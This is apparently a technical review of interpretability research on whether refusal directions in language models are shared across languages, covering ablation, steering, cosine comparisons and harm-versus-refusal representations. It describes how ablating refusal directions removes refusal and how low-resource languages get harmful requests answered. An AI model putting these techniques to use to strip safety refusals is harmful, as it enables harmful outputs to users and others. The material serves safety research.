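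In *COSMIC*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) deliberately removed this contrast in English. They computed directions while an added instruction made the models refuse every request, including harmless ones, then tested those directions on the same models without the instruction. In Qwen2.5 72B, removing such a direction led to compliance with 17% of harmful requests, compared with 89% when the training prompts had kept their contrast, even though the refusal mechanism was the same in both cases. In two Llama 3.1 models, the direction kept most or all of its effect, so losing the contrast does not always make the direction much less effective.

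Poor extraction is therefore the more likely explanation for Bashkir, though nobody has confirmed it. Ivanova also found signs that a refusal-related signal lies in later layers in Bashkir than in English, which could also cause the procedure to miss it. A direct test would put English under the same limits, computing its direction from about 20 refused prompts and choosing it with three. If that direction failed as the Tajik one does, the small number of prompts could explain the failure without anything unusual about Tajik.

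### Were there controls?

Ablation changes every layer and every token, so some loss of refusal might come from the disturbance alone. Removing a random direction would test this. Wang and colleagues report a comparison with two "random" vectors, but these are rejected candidates from the same difference-in-means procedure that produced the refusal direction, and the test covers only English requests to Llama 3.1 8B. Removing one vector left refusal at 100%. Removing the other cut refusal from 99% to 55%, but it also cut the model's score on a set of school science questions from 52.4 to 32.8, so a drop in refusal may reflect general damage to the model rather than the loss of its refusal direction.

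Ivanova reports no random-direction control. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, removed random directions from Qwen models and tested them on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Removing up to ten directions did not change the refusal rates of Qwen3 8B and 14B. In the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, the share of requests that got a harmful answer rose from 22% to 45%.

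*Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) tested steering vectors that lower refusal in LLaDA 8B, a model that fills in masked words across a whole passage instead of writing from left to right. The vectors transferred strongly between English and Chinese in both directions. The best LLaDA vector had no effect in Llama 3 8B. Separately trained models don't share coordinates, so the vector was probably little better than a random one in Llama, which makes this test a sort of accidental control for the transfer between languages.

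These results make the large effects hard to dismiss, since nothing suggests that an arbitrary vector could raise compliance in a well-protected language to 90% and leave the model's exam scores intact. The moderate effects are less certain. The Tajik direction raised compliance by 28 points in English and 47 in Belarusian, but a rejected candidate direction raised it by 44 points in Llama while harming the model. Ivanova does not report scores for general ability, so damage to the model could explain part of the apparent transfer from Tajik.

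A random direction is also a weak control, because removing one barely changes a typical activation in a space of thousands of dimensions. A stricter control would use a vector that separates two harmless topics in the source language, select it with the same filter, and remove it while the model answers harmful requests in the target language. None of these studies ran this control across languages.

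### Adding a direction

Adding the English direction complements ablation because it leaves the most room for refusal to increase in languages where models refuse too rarely for ablation to remove much. Wang and colleagues added English, German and Thai vectors to the same three models. Compliance fell to zero or close to it in most languages, and the vector's source language made little difference. Compliance again changed less in Yoruba, where the English vector lowered it from 58% to 28% in Gemma 2 9B.

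In Qwen2.5 14B, Ivanova found that the English vector reduced compliance from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Ivanova interprets the Bashkir and Tajik figures as a sign that the English direction has limited effect in languages the model represents poorly. They can also be read as evidence of transfer, since a vector computed without any Bashkir or Tajik text made the model refuse about half of the requests it had been answering in those languages. The proportion was nearly the same for Yoruba in Gemma.

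*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* added increasing amounts of a refusal vector pooled from ten high-resource languages to Qwen2.5 7B. Refusal also rose in low-resource languages, but it took more of the vector to reach its peak. This could happen if low-resource prompts activate a shared direction more weakly or if the direction is only partly shared, so the result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. Adding the vector also didn't always produce a refusal. In a second experiment, only prompts that a classifier had marked as harmful received the vector. About two thirds of the harmful requests that Qwen still answered had received it, compared with half for Llama 3.1 8B and 6% for Gemma.

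Wang and colleagues also switched models between refusing and answering within a single language. For each of six languages (German, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Thai and Chinese), they subtracted the average activation for harmful requests that the model refused from the average for those it answered. Subtracting the resulting vector from the activations of answered requests restored refusal in at least 75% of cases in every model and language. Adding it to those of refused requests produced compliance in 20% to 100% of cases. The harmful requests that a model answers thus seem to have too little activation along a direction it uses to refuse, which is consistent with the weaker-drive hypothesis. These results don't show whether that direction is the same in all six languages.

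Wang and colleagues and Ivanova report addition results only for harmful prompts, on which a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, also tested harmless prompts. At one layer, the method raises an activation's component along the English refusal direction to a set minimum. At the highest setting in Qwen2.5 7B, refusal of harmful requests in Igala, a Nigerian language, rose from 2% to 51%, and the model refused 6% of harmless requests. In Hausa, refusal of harmful requests rose from 4% to 55%, but the model also refused half of the harmless ones. Llama 3 8B refused nearly every harmless request in all six languages tested.

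Faruna then read 128 of the answers. In the models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, most of the supposed refusals were statements that the model did not understand the language. In Llama 3.1 70B, most were real refusals (92% in Yoruba and 84% in Igala). The study is small, with one annotator, and some of its figures for Llama 3 8B cannot be right. In Swahili, it reports a refusal rate of 46% before steering and a gain of 62 points, which would total 108%. Even so, statements of not understanding a language can be miscounted as refusals. This may also affect ablation results, because removing a refusal direction would not necessarily stop a model from saying that it cannot read Yoruba. Such statements could account for some of the 13% of Yoruba requests that Gemma did not answer after the ablation.

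The two larger claims about Arabic contradict each other. Faruna reports that adding the English direction does not raise refusal in Arabic and often lowers it, whereas Wang and colleagues found that adding a refusal direction lowers compliance across the languages they tested, including Arabic. But even before any steering, Qwen2.5 7B refuses 11% of harmful Arabic requests in Faruna's study and about 84% in the other. Because these baselines differ so much, the disagreement is probably more about how to recognize a refusal in Arabic than about what the directions do.

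### What transfer can establish

The ablation results rule out fully separate refusal mechanisms among languages in which a model reliably refuses. Removing a vector that had no part in refusing Thai requests could not have ended refusal in Thai while leaving the model otherwise intact. The evidence for Belarusian is nearly as good. The English vector both removes and adds refusal in Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba, which suggests some sharing. The failures in the other direction are only weak evidence against sharing, because problems with extraction could easily explain them.

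Removing one language's refusal direction can stop refusals in another even if the two directions are not identical, since a partial overlap can be enough to push refusal below its threshold. Both Wang and colleagues and Ivanova removed the whole component every time. Removing it gradually could reveal more. If two languages have the same direction and equally strong refusal signals, the model should stop refusing in both at the same fraction removed. If it keeps refusing in one language until much more of the component is gone, that language has either a stronger refusal signal or a direction that matches the removed one less closely.

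It is also unclear where the sharing occurs. A model might have a separate detector of harmful requests for each language, all feeding one shared direction that triggers refusal. Removing that direction would end refusal in every language whether the model had one detector or many, so this test can't distinguish the two cases. Wang and colleagues describe their analysis as downstream of the point where a model identifies harm. The difference matters to developers because, if the detectors are separate, improving detection in English would not improve it in Thai.

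A comparison in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* slightly favors the hypothesis that refusal directions have a shared part and a part specific to each language. In Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, removing the vector pooled from ten high-resource languages lowered refusal more than removing the English vector did. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two worked about equally well. The hypothesis predicts an advantage for the pooled vector, but that vector also rests on ten times as many prompts, which would make it more accurate even if all ten languages had exactly the same direction.

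Finally, the transfer experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, in which one direction accounts for most of the refusal, and that may no longer be typical. Winninger removed a single difference-in-means direction, computed from prompts in several languages, and measured how often the model then gave a harmful answer. The rate was 65% in Qwen2.5 7B but only 7% in Qwen3 8B and 6% in Qwen3 14B. With another method of finding directions, removing three raised the rate in Qwen3 8B to 62%, and removing five raised it to 73%. In Qwen3 14B, the rate was still only 19% with five removed. In models like these, two languages could share the strongest direction and differ in all the others, and an experiment that transfers one vector would not detect the difference.

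## The angles between refusal directions from different languages

Removing one language's refusal direction can end refusal in another even if the two directions only partly agree. Researchers can measure the agreement more directly by finding the angle between directions computed in each language. Wang and colleagues describe the directions as approximately parallel. Two studies from 2026 find much larger angles, some close to 90°, although all three studies tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The studies differ in which prompts they contrast and how they compute the directions, and either difference can change an angle by tens of degrees.

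### Three measures and their chance levels

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25 = 0.96, an angle of 16°. A cosine of 0.9 corresponds to 26° and 0.5 to 60°. Two random directions in d dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Their cosine is typically about 1/√d in size, or 0.016 in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B. Two directions can therefore have a cosine far above chance and still overlap little. A cosine of 0.2 is about 13 times the typical size for random directions, but in the toy model of ablation, removing one direction reduces the activation's extent along the other by only 4%.

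Some studies describe a concept by a plane or a larger subspace instead of a single direction. Two such subspaces can be compared by their principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. The floor and a wall of a room have principal angles of 0° and 90°, because they share one line and are otherwise perpendicular. If the columns of A are perpendicular unit vectors that span one subspace, and the columns of B are the same for the other, the singular values of AᵀB are the cosines of the principal angles.

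Larger subspaces tend to have smaller angles between them by chance. In 4,096 dimensions, the first principal angle is about 88° between two random planes and about 86° between two random eight-dimensional subspaces. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) compares eight-dimensional subspaces from two languages, so it uses random subspaces of the same size as a baseline. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) similarly corrects its overlap scores for chance.

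The silhouette score measures how well two groups of points separate. For each point, let a be the average distance to the rest of its own group and b the average distance to the other group. The point's score is (b − a)/max(a, b), so a point with a = 4 and b = 5 scores 0.2. The overall score is the average over all points. It is about 0 for random labels and nearly 1 for tight, distant clusters.

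A model can separate two groups even when their silhouette score is low. For example, two round clouds of points in 4,000 dimensions might have a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension and centers 10 apart. A threshold halfway between the centers separates them almost perfectly. But points within a cloud are about 89.4 apart and points in different clouds about 90.0, so the score is only 0.006. The effect is smaller for real activations, which vary mostly in far fewer dimensions.

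### Roughly parallel directions

Wang and colleagues took each source language's refusal direction at its chosen layer and token position and computed its cosine with the other languages' difference-in-means vectors at every layer and every token position after the request. The similarity peaks near where the source direction was taken, around layer 12 in Llama 3.1 8B, layers 15 to 19 in Qwen2.5 7B and layers 19 to 23 in Gemma 2 9B. They call the cosines consistently high but present them as heatmaps without a table of values, so it is hard to say how close to parallel the directions are.

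Wang and colleagues also plotted the activations in two dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. The arrows from harmless to harmful requests look parallel across languages, but such a plot can exaggerate the agreement. For example, two directions with a cosine of 0.5 might each combine a shared part with a part of its own. If the plot shows only the shared part, their arrows look exactly parallel. Wang and colleagues also note that their arrows are illustrative and do not strictly connect the centers of the groups.

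Some of the agreement must come from the prompts. PolyRefuse translates the same requests into every language, so differences in topic and style between the harmful and harmless requests carry over along with any difference in refusal. A model that represents meaning similarly across languages would produce roughly parallel vectors for almost any such contrast. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) also finds close alignment between sentiment directions. Averaged over all layers, the Javanese direction has a cosine with a pooled multilingual direction of 0.94 in Qwen 3 and 0.97 in Llama 3.2. High cosines are therefore not specific to refusal, and the ablation results are needed to connect Wang and colleagues' vectors with refusal.

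Languages differed most clearly in how well harmful and harmless requests separate. In Llama 3.1 8B, the silhouette score for this separation was 0.50 in English, 0.22 in German, 0.24 in Thai and 0.23 in Chinese. The score fell much less in Gemma 2 9B, which refuses more reliably outside English, from 0.31 in English to between 0.28 and 0.29 in the other three languages. In the plots, the harmful requests that a model answered lie between the refused ones and the harmless ones. Because of this pattern, Wang and colleagues lean toward the explanation that languages share a refusal direction, but harmful requests activate it less strongly outside English.

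Yoruba fits this account badly. Its silhouette score in Llama was 0.32, higher than German's, although the model answers most harmful requests in Yoruba and very few in German. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a compact cluster of harmful Yoruba requests. That is plausible, because halving every distance in Yoruba would halve the step from harmless to harmful without changing the score. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) reports that activations in lower-resource languages resemble one another more at most layers. The weaker-drive hypothesis concerns the length of the step, which the silhouette score does not measure.

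### Comparing at one layer

Ivanova repeated the analysis on Qwen2.5 14B, mainly at layer 30 of 48. The Belarusian direction was closely aligned with the English one, but the Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba directions diverged from it. The cosine between Bashkir and English was about −0.01, which is no larger than expected between two random directions in the model's 5,120 dimensions (about ±0.014). The silhouette scores were 0.36 in English, 0.17 in Belarusian, 0.09 in Yoruba, 0.07 in Tajik and 0.05 in Bashkir.

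These scores are hard to compare across models. Yoruba scored 0.29 in Qwen2.5 7B and 0.09 in the 14B model, even though the 14B model refuses more often in Yoruba. English scored about the same in both models.

When Ivanova compared all layers and token positions, the Bashkir alignment peaked at layers 35 to 40 and the Tajik one at layers 20 to 25. A comparison at layer 30 could therefore miss a shared direction. Suppose the model writes its refusal signal into the residual stream along the same direction in English and Bashkir, but by layer 28 in English and only by layer 36 in Bashkir. The two difference vectors would look unrelated at layer 30 but point the same way at layer 38.

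The late peak is only a hint of such a delay. Ivanova reports where the peak is but not how high it is, and a search over 48 layers and five token positions always finds a maximum somewhere. The largest of 240 random cosines in this space would be about 0.04, so a peak of 0.3 would be meaningful but one of 0.05 would not. If the comparison keeps the Bashkir vector fixed, the peak may also just mark the layer that vector came from.

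A cosine of −0.01 is surprisingly low even if the two languages have separate refusal mechanisms. The Bashkir prompts are translations of the English ones, so shared differences in topic should push the cosine above zero. The Bashkir vector seems to share almost nothing with the English one, whether refusal or topic. It also failed to suppress refusal in Bashkir, so its angle to the English vector is weak evidence of how the model refuses there.

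### How far apart two estimates of one direction can be

The cosine between random directions sets a floor for comparison, and measurement noise sets a ceiling that can be well below 1. In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) measured this noise for sentiment in English, Hausa and Yoruba. They used pairs of messages about the same topic, one pleased and one annoyed. They split the topics in half, computed a difference-in-means direction from each half, and took the cosine between the two directions.

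At the final token, these cosines were 0.74 to 0.87 in English, 0.59 to 0.76 in Hausa and 0.10 to 0.40 in Yoruba, depending on the model. Two Yoruba samples could thus give nearly perpendicular directions. Classifiers trained at the same layers still classified Yoruba sentiment correctly 63% to 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A standard formula from psychology estimates the effect on comparisons between languages. If the halves of a sample agree with cosine r, the full sample has a reliability of g(r) = 2r/(1 + r). Two identical directions would then show a measured cosine of about

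√(g(r_A) · g(r_B))

For English and Yoruba in these models, the formula gives cosines of 0.41 to 0.73. A researcher who found a cosine of 0.41 might conclude that the two languages share little, although noise alone could have lowered it from 1. Said and colleagues use the formula to compare different sources of text in one language, and they warn that its assumptions may not hold for activations.

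Refusal may be easier to measure than sentiment, and each half contained only about 30 pairs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measured how quickly difference-in-means vectors stabilize as prompts are added. For most of its datasets, cosine similarity to a vector computed from 500 pairs passed 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. So the 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts that Wang and colleagues used are probably enough in languages that a model handles well. For Yoruba or Bashkir, this would need to be checked by splitting the prompts and comparing the directions from each half.

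### Large angles from classifier weights

*Minionese* reports much larger angles. It uses 385 harmful prompts in 18 languages, each paired with a harmless version that differs only in the harmful phrase. For each language and layer, the researchers trained logistic regression classifiers to separate the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, and took the space spanned by the classifiers' weights as the harmfulness subspace. They list two categories of prompts, so the subspace can have at most two dimensions. The result concerns the harm direction, not strictly the refusal direction, although the activations come from the last token before the answer, one of the positions where Wang and colleagues looked for refusal.

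In high-resource languages such as Spanish, German and Chinese, the first principal angle with English was 40° to 65°, depending on the model. In Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese, it averaged about 85° to 90°, roughly what random subspaces would give. The angles stayed broadly stable from early to late layers, so a poor choice of layer is less likely to explain them, though this check would miss a direction that appears several layers later in one language than in another.

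An angle of 65° has a cosine of 0.42. In the toy model of ablation, removing one of two directions separated by that angle leaves 82% of the activation's component along the other, so refusal should survive. Yet in two of the three models that *Minionese* examines, removing one language's direction nearly ended refusal in other well-protected languages. Either the angles overstate how far apart the languages are, or the classifiers found something other than the direction that controls refusal.

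Classifier weights differ from difference-in-means vectors even within one language. A difference-in-means vector only connects the centers of the two groups of prompts, whereas a classifier is trained to separate the individual prompts, so it gives more weight to directions in which the prompts vary little. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared the two methods in one layer of a small model, using questions that the model either declined or answered wrongly. The cosine between the two directions was 0.46, an angle of 63°. Two methods applied to the same activations thus gave directions about as far apart as those *Minionese* finds for English and another major language.

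Classifier weights are also less stable. Said and colleagues computed both kinds of direction on each half of their data, and the difference-in-means directions from the two halves agreed better than the classifier weights in all 23 comparisons. At the final token in English, classifier weights from the two halves had cosines of 0.40 to 0.68, or angles of 47° to 67°. In Yoruba, the cosines were −0.02 to 0.18, or 80° to 91°. *Minionese* reports very similar ranges between languages, but here both vectors come from the same language.

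The comparison is not exact, because *Minionese* has more than ten times as many pairs as each of those halves. It also uses translations of the same prompts, so its languages should share some of the sampling noise. But with 770 prompts in 4,096 dimensions, many different sets of weights can still separate the prompts perfectly. *Minionese* does not report the angle between classifiers trained on two halves of the English prompts, which would show how much of the 40° to 65° is noise.

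Even a real angle between two directions may have less effect than its size suggests. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) split 941 users into two halves and fitted a preference direction on each. The two directions had a cosine of only 0.37, but their scores for new pairs of answers had a correlation of 0.92. This can happen when two vectors differ mainly along dimensions where the activations barely vary.

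### Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili

The strongest case against a shared direction comes from Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They translated harmful questions from the English collection Do-Not-Answer into four African languages, and native speakers corrected the translations. The native speakers then wrote localized versions, using wording natural to their communities. The researchers computed difference-in-means directions at the final input token in layer 16 of each model.

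The table shows the cosine with the English direction, first for the literal translations and then for the localized versions.

| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.07 / 0.07 | −0.02 / −0.07 | −0.15 / −0.15 | 0.08 / 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.15 / −0.14 | −0.03 / −0.06 | 0.46 / 0.46 | 0.12 / 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.04 / 0.02 | 0.03 / −0.07 | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.14 / 0.11 |

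Oppong and colleagues also report a retained component, which is the cosine multiplied by the length of the other language's vector relative to the English one. It is 27% for Swahili in Llama and below 10% everywhere else. Dividing it by the cosine gives relative lengths of 0.28 to 0.60, so the step from safe to harmful is shorter than in English in all 12 cases, as the weaker-drive hypothesis predicts. The retained component alone cannot distinguish a weak signal from a different direction, because a parallel vector half as long as the English one would also retain only 50%.

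The safe prompts are a serious problem because their sources differ across languages. The English ones come from a prompt-safety collection, the Twi ones from a corpus of parallel English and Twi sentences, and those in the other three languages from the Aya collections of instructions. The harmful prompts are all questions in the style of Do-Not-Answer. Subtracting the averages therefore also captures differences in genre, length and format, which vary by language. If two languages had identical refusal directions, but each difference vector also contained an unrelated genre component three times as long, the cosine between the difference vectors would be 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1.

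The negative values point to the same problem. In Mistral, the cosine between the Swahili and English directions is −0.15, more than nine times the typical chance value in magnitude. None of the four hypotheses predicts that harmful requests in Swahili would move activations away from the direction they take in English, but a systematic difference between the collections could produce this result. Such a difference cannot explain everything, because Hausa and Swahili use safe prompts from the same collection, yet their cosines with English in Llama are −0.03 and 0.46. Native speakers who read Llama's answers also found that it refused more sensibly in Swahili than in the other three languages. By contrast, *Minionese* found that harmful and harmless prompts in Swahili barely separate along its main refusal direction in the same model.

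The cosines between the literal and localized directions ranged from 0.95 to 0.996. Oppong and colleagues take this as evidence that the models understand both versions but fail to connect them to refusal. But high values were almost guaranteed, because both vectors start from the same safe average. If the two harmful averages lie 10 units from the safe one and 1 unit from each other, the cosine is 0.995 whatever the model understood. Some rewrites also change very little. In one Swahili example, the two versions differ only in the word for "fake". Localization had no consistent effect on alignment with English. It lowered the retained component for Hausa in Qwen from 1.0% to −2.2% and raised it for Amharic from −1.2% to 0.5%.

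Oppong and colleagues say that no moderate-resource language can serve as a control, because models of this size don't reliably refuse in any of them. But Llama 3.1 8B refuses about 90% of harmful requests in Thai. Running the same procedure on Thai or German, with safe prompts from an unrelated collection, would show whether the method can detect a direction that ablation has already shown to transfer. Without that check, the near-zero cosines are weak evidence of separate mechanisms.

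### Refusal cones

All of these comparisons assume that each language has one refusal direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, questioned this assumption for English. They used gradient descent, rather than averaging activations, to search for refusal directions. Adding more of such a direction must make refusal more likely, and ablating it must stop refusals while leaving answers to harmless requests nearly unchanged.

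They then searched for several perpendicular directions b₁ to b_N such that every mixture

λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero,

also has these properties. Such a set of mixtures is a refusal cone. They found cones of up to five dimensions in the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, although the weakest directions in a cone worked less well as they added dimensions. Larger Qwen models supported cones of more dimensions than smaller ones.

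Perpendicular directions can still affect each other. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated one refusal direction, activations in later layers also had a smaller component along a second, perpendicular direction, because the layers in between combine information from both. They therefore used a stricter test, counting two directions as independent only if ablating either one left the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions passed this test, and ablating more of them together in Gemma 2 2B suppressed refusal further.

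Perpendicular refusal directions in two languages do not establish separate mechanisms, because a model can have perpendicular refusal directions in English alone. If English and Korean share a cone of refusal directions, the extraction method might find one direction in English and a different one in Korean. These two could be perpendicular even though both control refusal in both languages.

*Minionese* extends the idea across languages, but without intervening on the model. It fits five perpendicular directions to stored activations and calculates each direction's margin, which is how far apart harmful and harmless prompts lie along it. The first direction has the following margins.

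| Model | Margin in English | Average margin in other languages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.7 | 5.3 | 0.55 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 6.1 | 3.8 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.8 | 0.75 | 0.27 |

The margins depend on the scale of each model's activations, so only the ratios are comparable between models. Llama's low ratio fits Wang and colleagues' finding that Llama separates harmful from harmless requests much less clearly outside English. In the lowest-resource languages, even the first direction has a margin near zero in all three models. Outside English, the other four directions have average margins near or below zero. For the second direction, the average is −0.4 in Aya and −0.9 in Qwen. *Minionese* concludes that refusal across languages is effectively one-dimensional.

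The fitting procedure favors this conclusion because its objective adds the average margin in the other languages to the English margin, with equal weight. It therefore selects directions that work across languages, so the first direction's success is partly a result of how it was fitted. Fitting the directions on some languages and measuring the margins in others would remove this advantage.

The other problem is that, if the margin is the difference between the two averages along a direction, the later directions would look useless on average whether or not the model had a five-dimensional refusal cone. Each language has only one difference vector, and its margin is the component of that vector along the direction. Once the first direction points along the English difference vector, every perpendicular direction has an English margin of exactly zero. Suppose the difference vectors are (10,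 0) in English, (5, 2) in Arabic and (5, −2) in Japanese. The first axis then has margins of 10, 5 and 5, and the second has margins of 0, 2 and −2, which average to zero.

In this example, the second axis contains the parts of the Arabic and Japanese directions that the English direction lacks. The later directions in *Minionese* show some of this structure. Aya's second direction has negative margins in Japanese and Korean, and Qwen's third stands out in Arabic. These results fit a shared direction with language-specific parts at least as well as a single shared dimension. The size of the first margin doesn't distinguish between these explanations either, because a ratio of 0.55 could come from a parallel vector 55% as long or from an equally long one at an angle of 57°.

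Interventions could test whether the other dimensions of the English cone matter in other languages. Researchers could find a cone in English with Wollschläger and colleagues' method, ablate its directions one at a time while the model reads German or Thai, and see which ablations still stop refusals.

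## Whether models recognize harm in requests they fail to refuse

Llama 3.1 8B answers 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba. It may process them like harmless requests, or it may represent them as harmful and answer anyway. The angle between the Yoruba and English refusal directions can't distinguish these possibilities, because the directions are computed from averages over many requests. Researchers have therefore tested whether a model's activations on the harmful requests it answers resemble its activations on those it refuses. This comparison is informative only if a model can represent harm and refusal separately.

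### Two token positions

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that several open chat models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from refusal. They had noticed that refusal depends heavily on the fixed tokens that the chat format places after the user's text, even though the model has already processed the whole request by then. They therefore compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the full prompt.

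At each position, they compared activations for the requests the model handled wrongly with those for two reference groups, the harmful requests it refused and the harmless requests it answered. Harmful requests that the model answered were closer to the refused harmful group at the last token of the request, but closer to the answered harmless group at the last token of the prompt. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the opposite pattern. Activations therefore group by harm at the end of the request and by whether the model is about to refuse at the end of the prompt.

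The difference between the group averages at the end of the request gives a harm direction. Zhao and colleagues report that its cosine with the refusal direction is only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either direction to a harmless request can make a model refuse, so they needed a test that would distinguish them. After each request, they asked whether it could cause harm and told the model to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a request about baking a cake, the model replied "No". Adding the harm direction changed the reply to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a harmful request, either subtracting the harm direction or adding the refusal direction changed the reply from "Certainly" to "No".

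Zhao and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgment of harm. The test doesn't quite show this, because "No" is also a typical way to begin a refusal. In reply to a reader's question, they said that the refusal direction mostly elicits such words directly. If so, a "No" after steering is weak evidence of how the model judged the request. The test does show that the two directions are distinct, because they push the same reply in opposite ways. *HARC* (2026) later found the two directions separable in five model families.

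Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests and found that the harm representation barely changed. On Qwen2, a detector based on that representation caught 75% of harmful prompts that used persuasion to avoid a refusal, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a model trained to detect harmful content. So a model can stop refusing harmful requests while still representing them as harmful. It might also fail to refuse requests in Swahili that it represents as harmful, simply because its safety training contained little Swahili.

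### Harm scores in 23 languages

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) argue that models often recognize harm in requests they fail to refuse. Their study, *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, covers 23 languages, grouped by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Ten high-resource languages each make up more than 1% of the archive, and seven medium-resource languages each make up 0.1% to 1%. The six low-resource languages, each below 0.1%, are Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

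On average, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource languages. In the low-resource languages, Gemma refused 70.3%, Llama 32.5% and Qwen 28.8%. The models refused about 10% of harmless requests in these languages.

Aziz and colleagues computed one difference-in-means direction from the ten high-resource languages and measured how far each prompt's activation extends along it. They call this number the harmfulness score. To measure how well the score separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, they used the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. For example, if the harmful prompts score 7, 5 and 4 and the harmless ones score 4.5, 1 and 0, the harmful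 prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.89.

Most of the AUCs were above 0.85, including several for languages in which the model rarely refused, even though the direction was derived without any low-resource text. But harmful prompts scored lower in the low-resource languages. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if every score in a language falls by the same amount.

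### A shared direction with a fixed threshold

A model can separate harmful from harmless requests and still answer many of the harmful ones. Suppose a model gives each request a harm score and refuses those above 6, in any language. In English, harmful requests average 10 and harmless ones 0. In another language, harmful requests average 5. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, the model refuses 98% of harmful requests in English and 31% in the other language.

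Scores for harmful requests can fall in this way for two reasons. The gap between harmful and harmless requests may be smaller (a smaller s in the earlier formula x = m + s·r), or all scores in the language may be lower by the same amount (a change in m). Both give the same refusal rate for harmful requests, but they respond differently to steering.

| | Average score (harmful / harmless) | AUC | Refused (harmful / harmless) | Refused after adding 5 to every score |
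|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10 / 0 | over 0.99 | 98% / 0.1% | 100% / 31% |
| Other language, smaller gap | 5 / 0 | 0.96 | 31% / 0.1% | 98% / 31% |
| Other language, all scores lower | 5 / −5 | over 0.99 | 31% / 0% | 98% / 0.1% |

If all scores in a language are 5 lower than in English, adding 5 restores the English behavior exactly. In English, the same addition raises the refusal rate for harmful requests by two points and makes the model refuse 31% of harmless ones. Using one steering strength for every language therefore either leaves harmful requests unrefused in some languages or blocks harmless ones in others. A developer who chose the strength using English prompts would probably set it too low for Khmer, since Aziz and colleagues found that refusal in lower-resource languages peaked at larger strengths in Qwen.

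If the gap is smaller, the model makes some mistakes even at a strength chosen for that language. The best compromise in the second row is to add 3.5, which puts the threshold halfway between the two groups. The model then refuses 89% of harmful requests and 11% of harmless ones. The real data look more like this case, because the scores for harmful requests fall most clearly and the AUC is usually below 1.

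### Calibrating the decision for each language

Aziz and colleagues propose a fix that keeps one steering strength per model but uses a small classifier, adapted to each language, to decide when to steer. They first compute a separate harm direction for each of the ten high-resource languages. The classifier takes as input a prompt's coordinates in the ten-dimensional space that these directions span. They train it on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts from each high-resource language, plus 32 of each from the target language, and set its threshold on the same data.

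If the classifier labels a prompt harmful, the method adds the pooled harm direction to the activations at one layer. Otherwise, it removes the component along that direction, which should reduce mistaken refusals. The amount added is the upper quartile of harmful scores in the high-resource languages minus the lower quartile of harmless ones. In the invented example, this is 12.7, which is enough to make the model refuse a typical harmless request too. An addition this large is usable only because the classifier labels most harmless prompts correctly, so the method doesn't apply it to them.

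Aziz and colleagues measure success by selectivity, which is the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones, in percentage points. They compare their method with two earlier ones, CAST and AdaSteer. CAST adds a steering vector when a prompt's activation is similar enough to a stored condition vector. AdaSteer adjusts the steering strength for each prompt based on the prompt's position along a refusal direction and a harm direction. The table shows average selectivity in the six low-resource languages.

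| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 15.3 | 60.1 | 26.6 | 34.0 |
| New method, high-resource data only | 38.6 | 75.6 | 19.0 | 44.4 |
| New method with 32 target-language examples per class | 42.4 | 79.6 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| CAST with the same data | 15.4 | 63.0 | 22.5 | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer with the same data | 11.3 | 7.8 | 1.3 | 6.8 |

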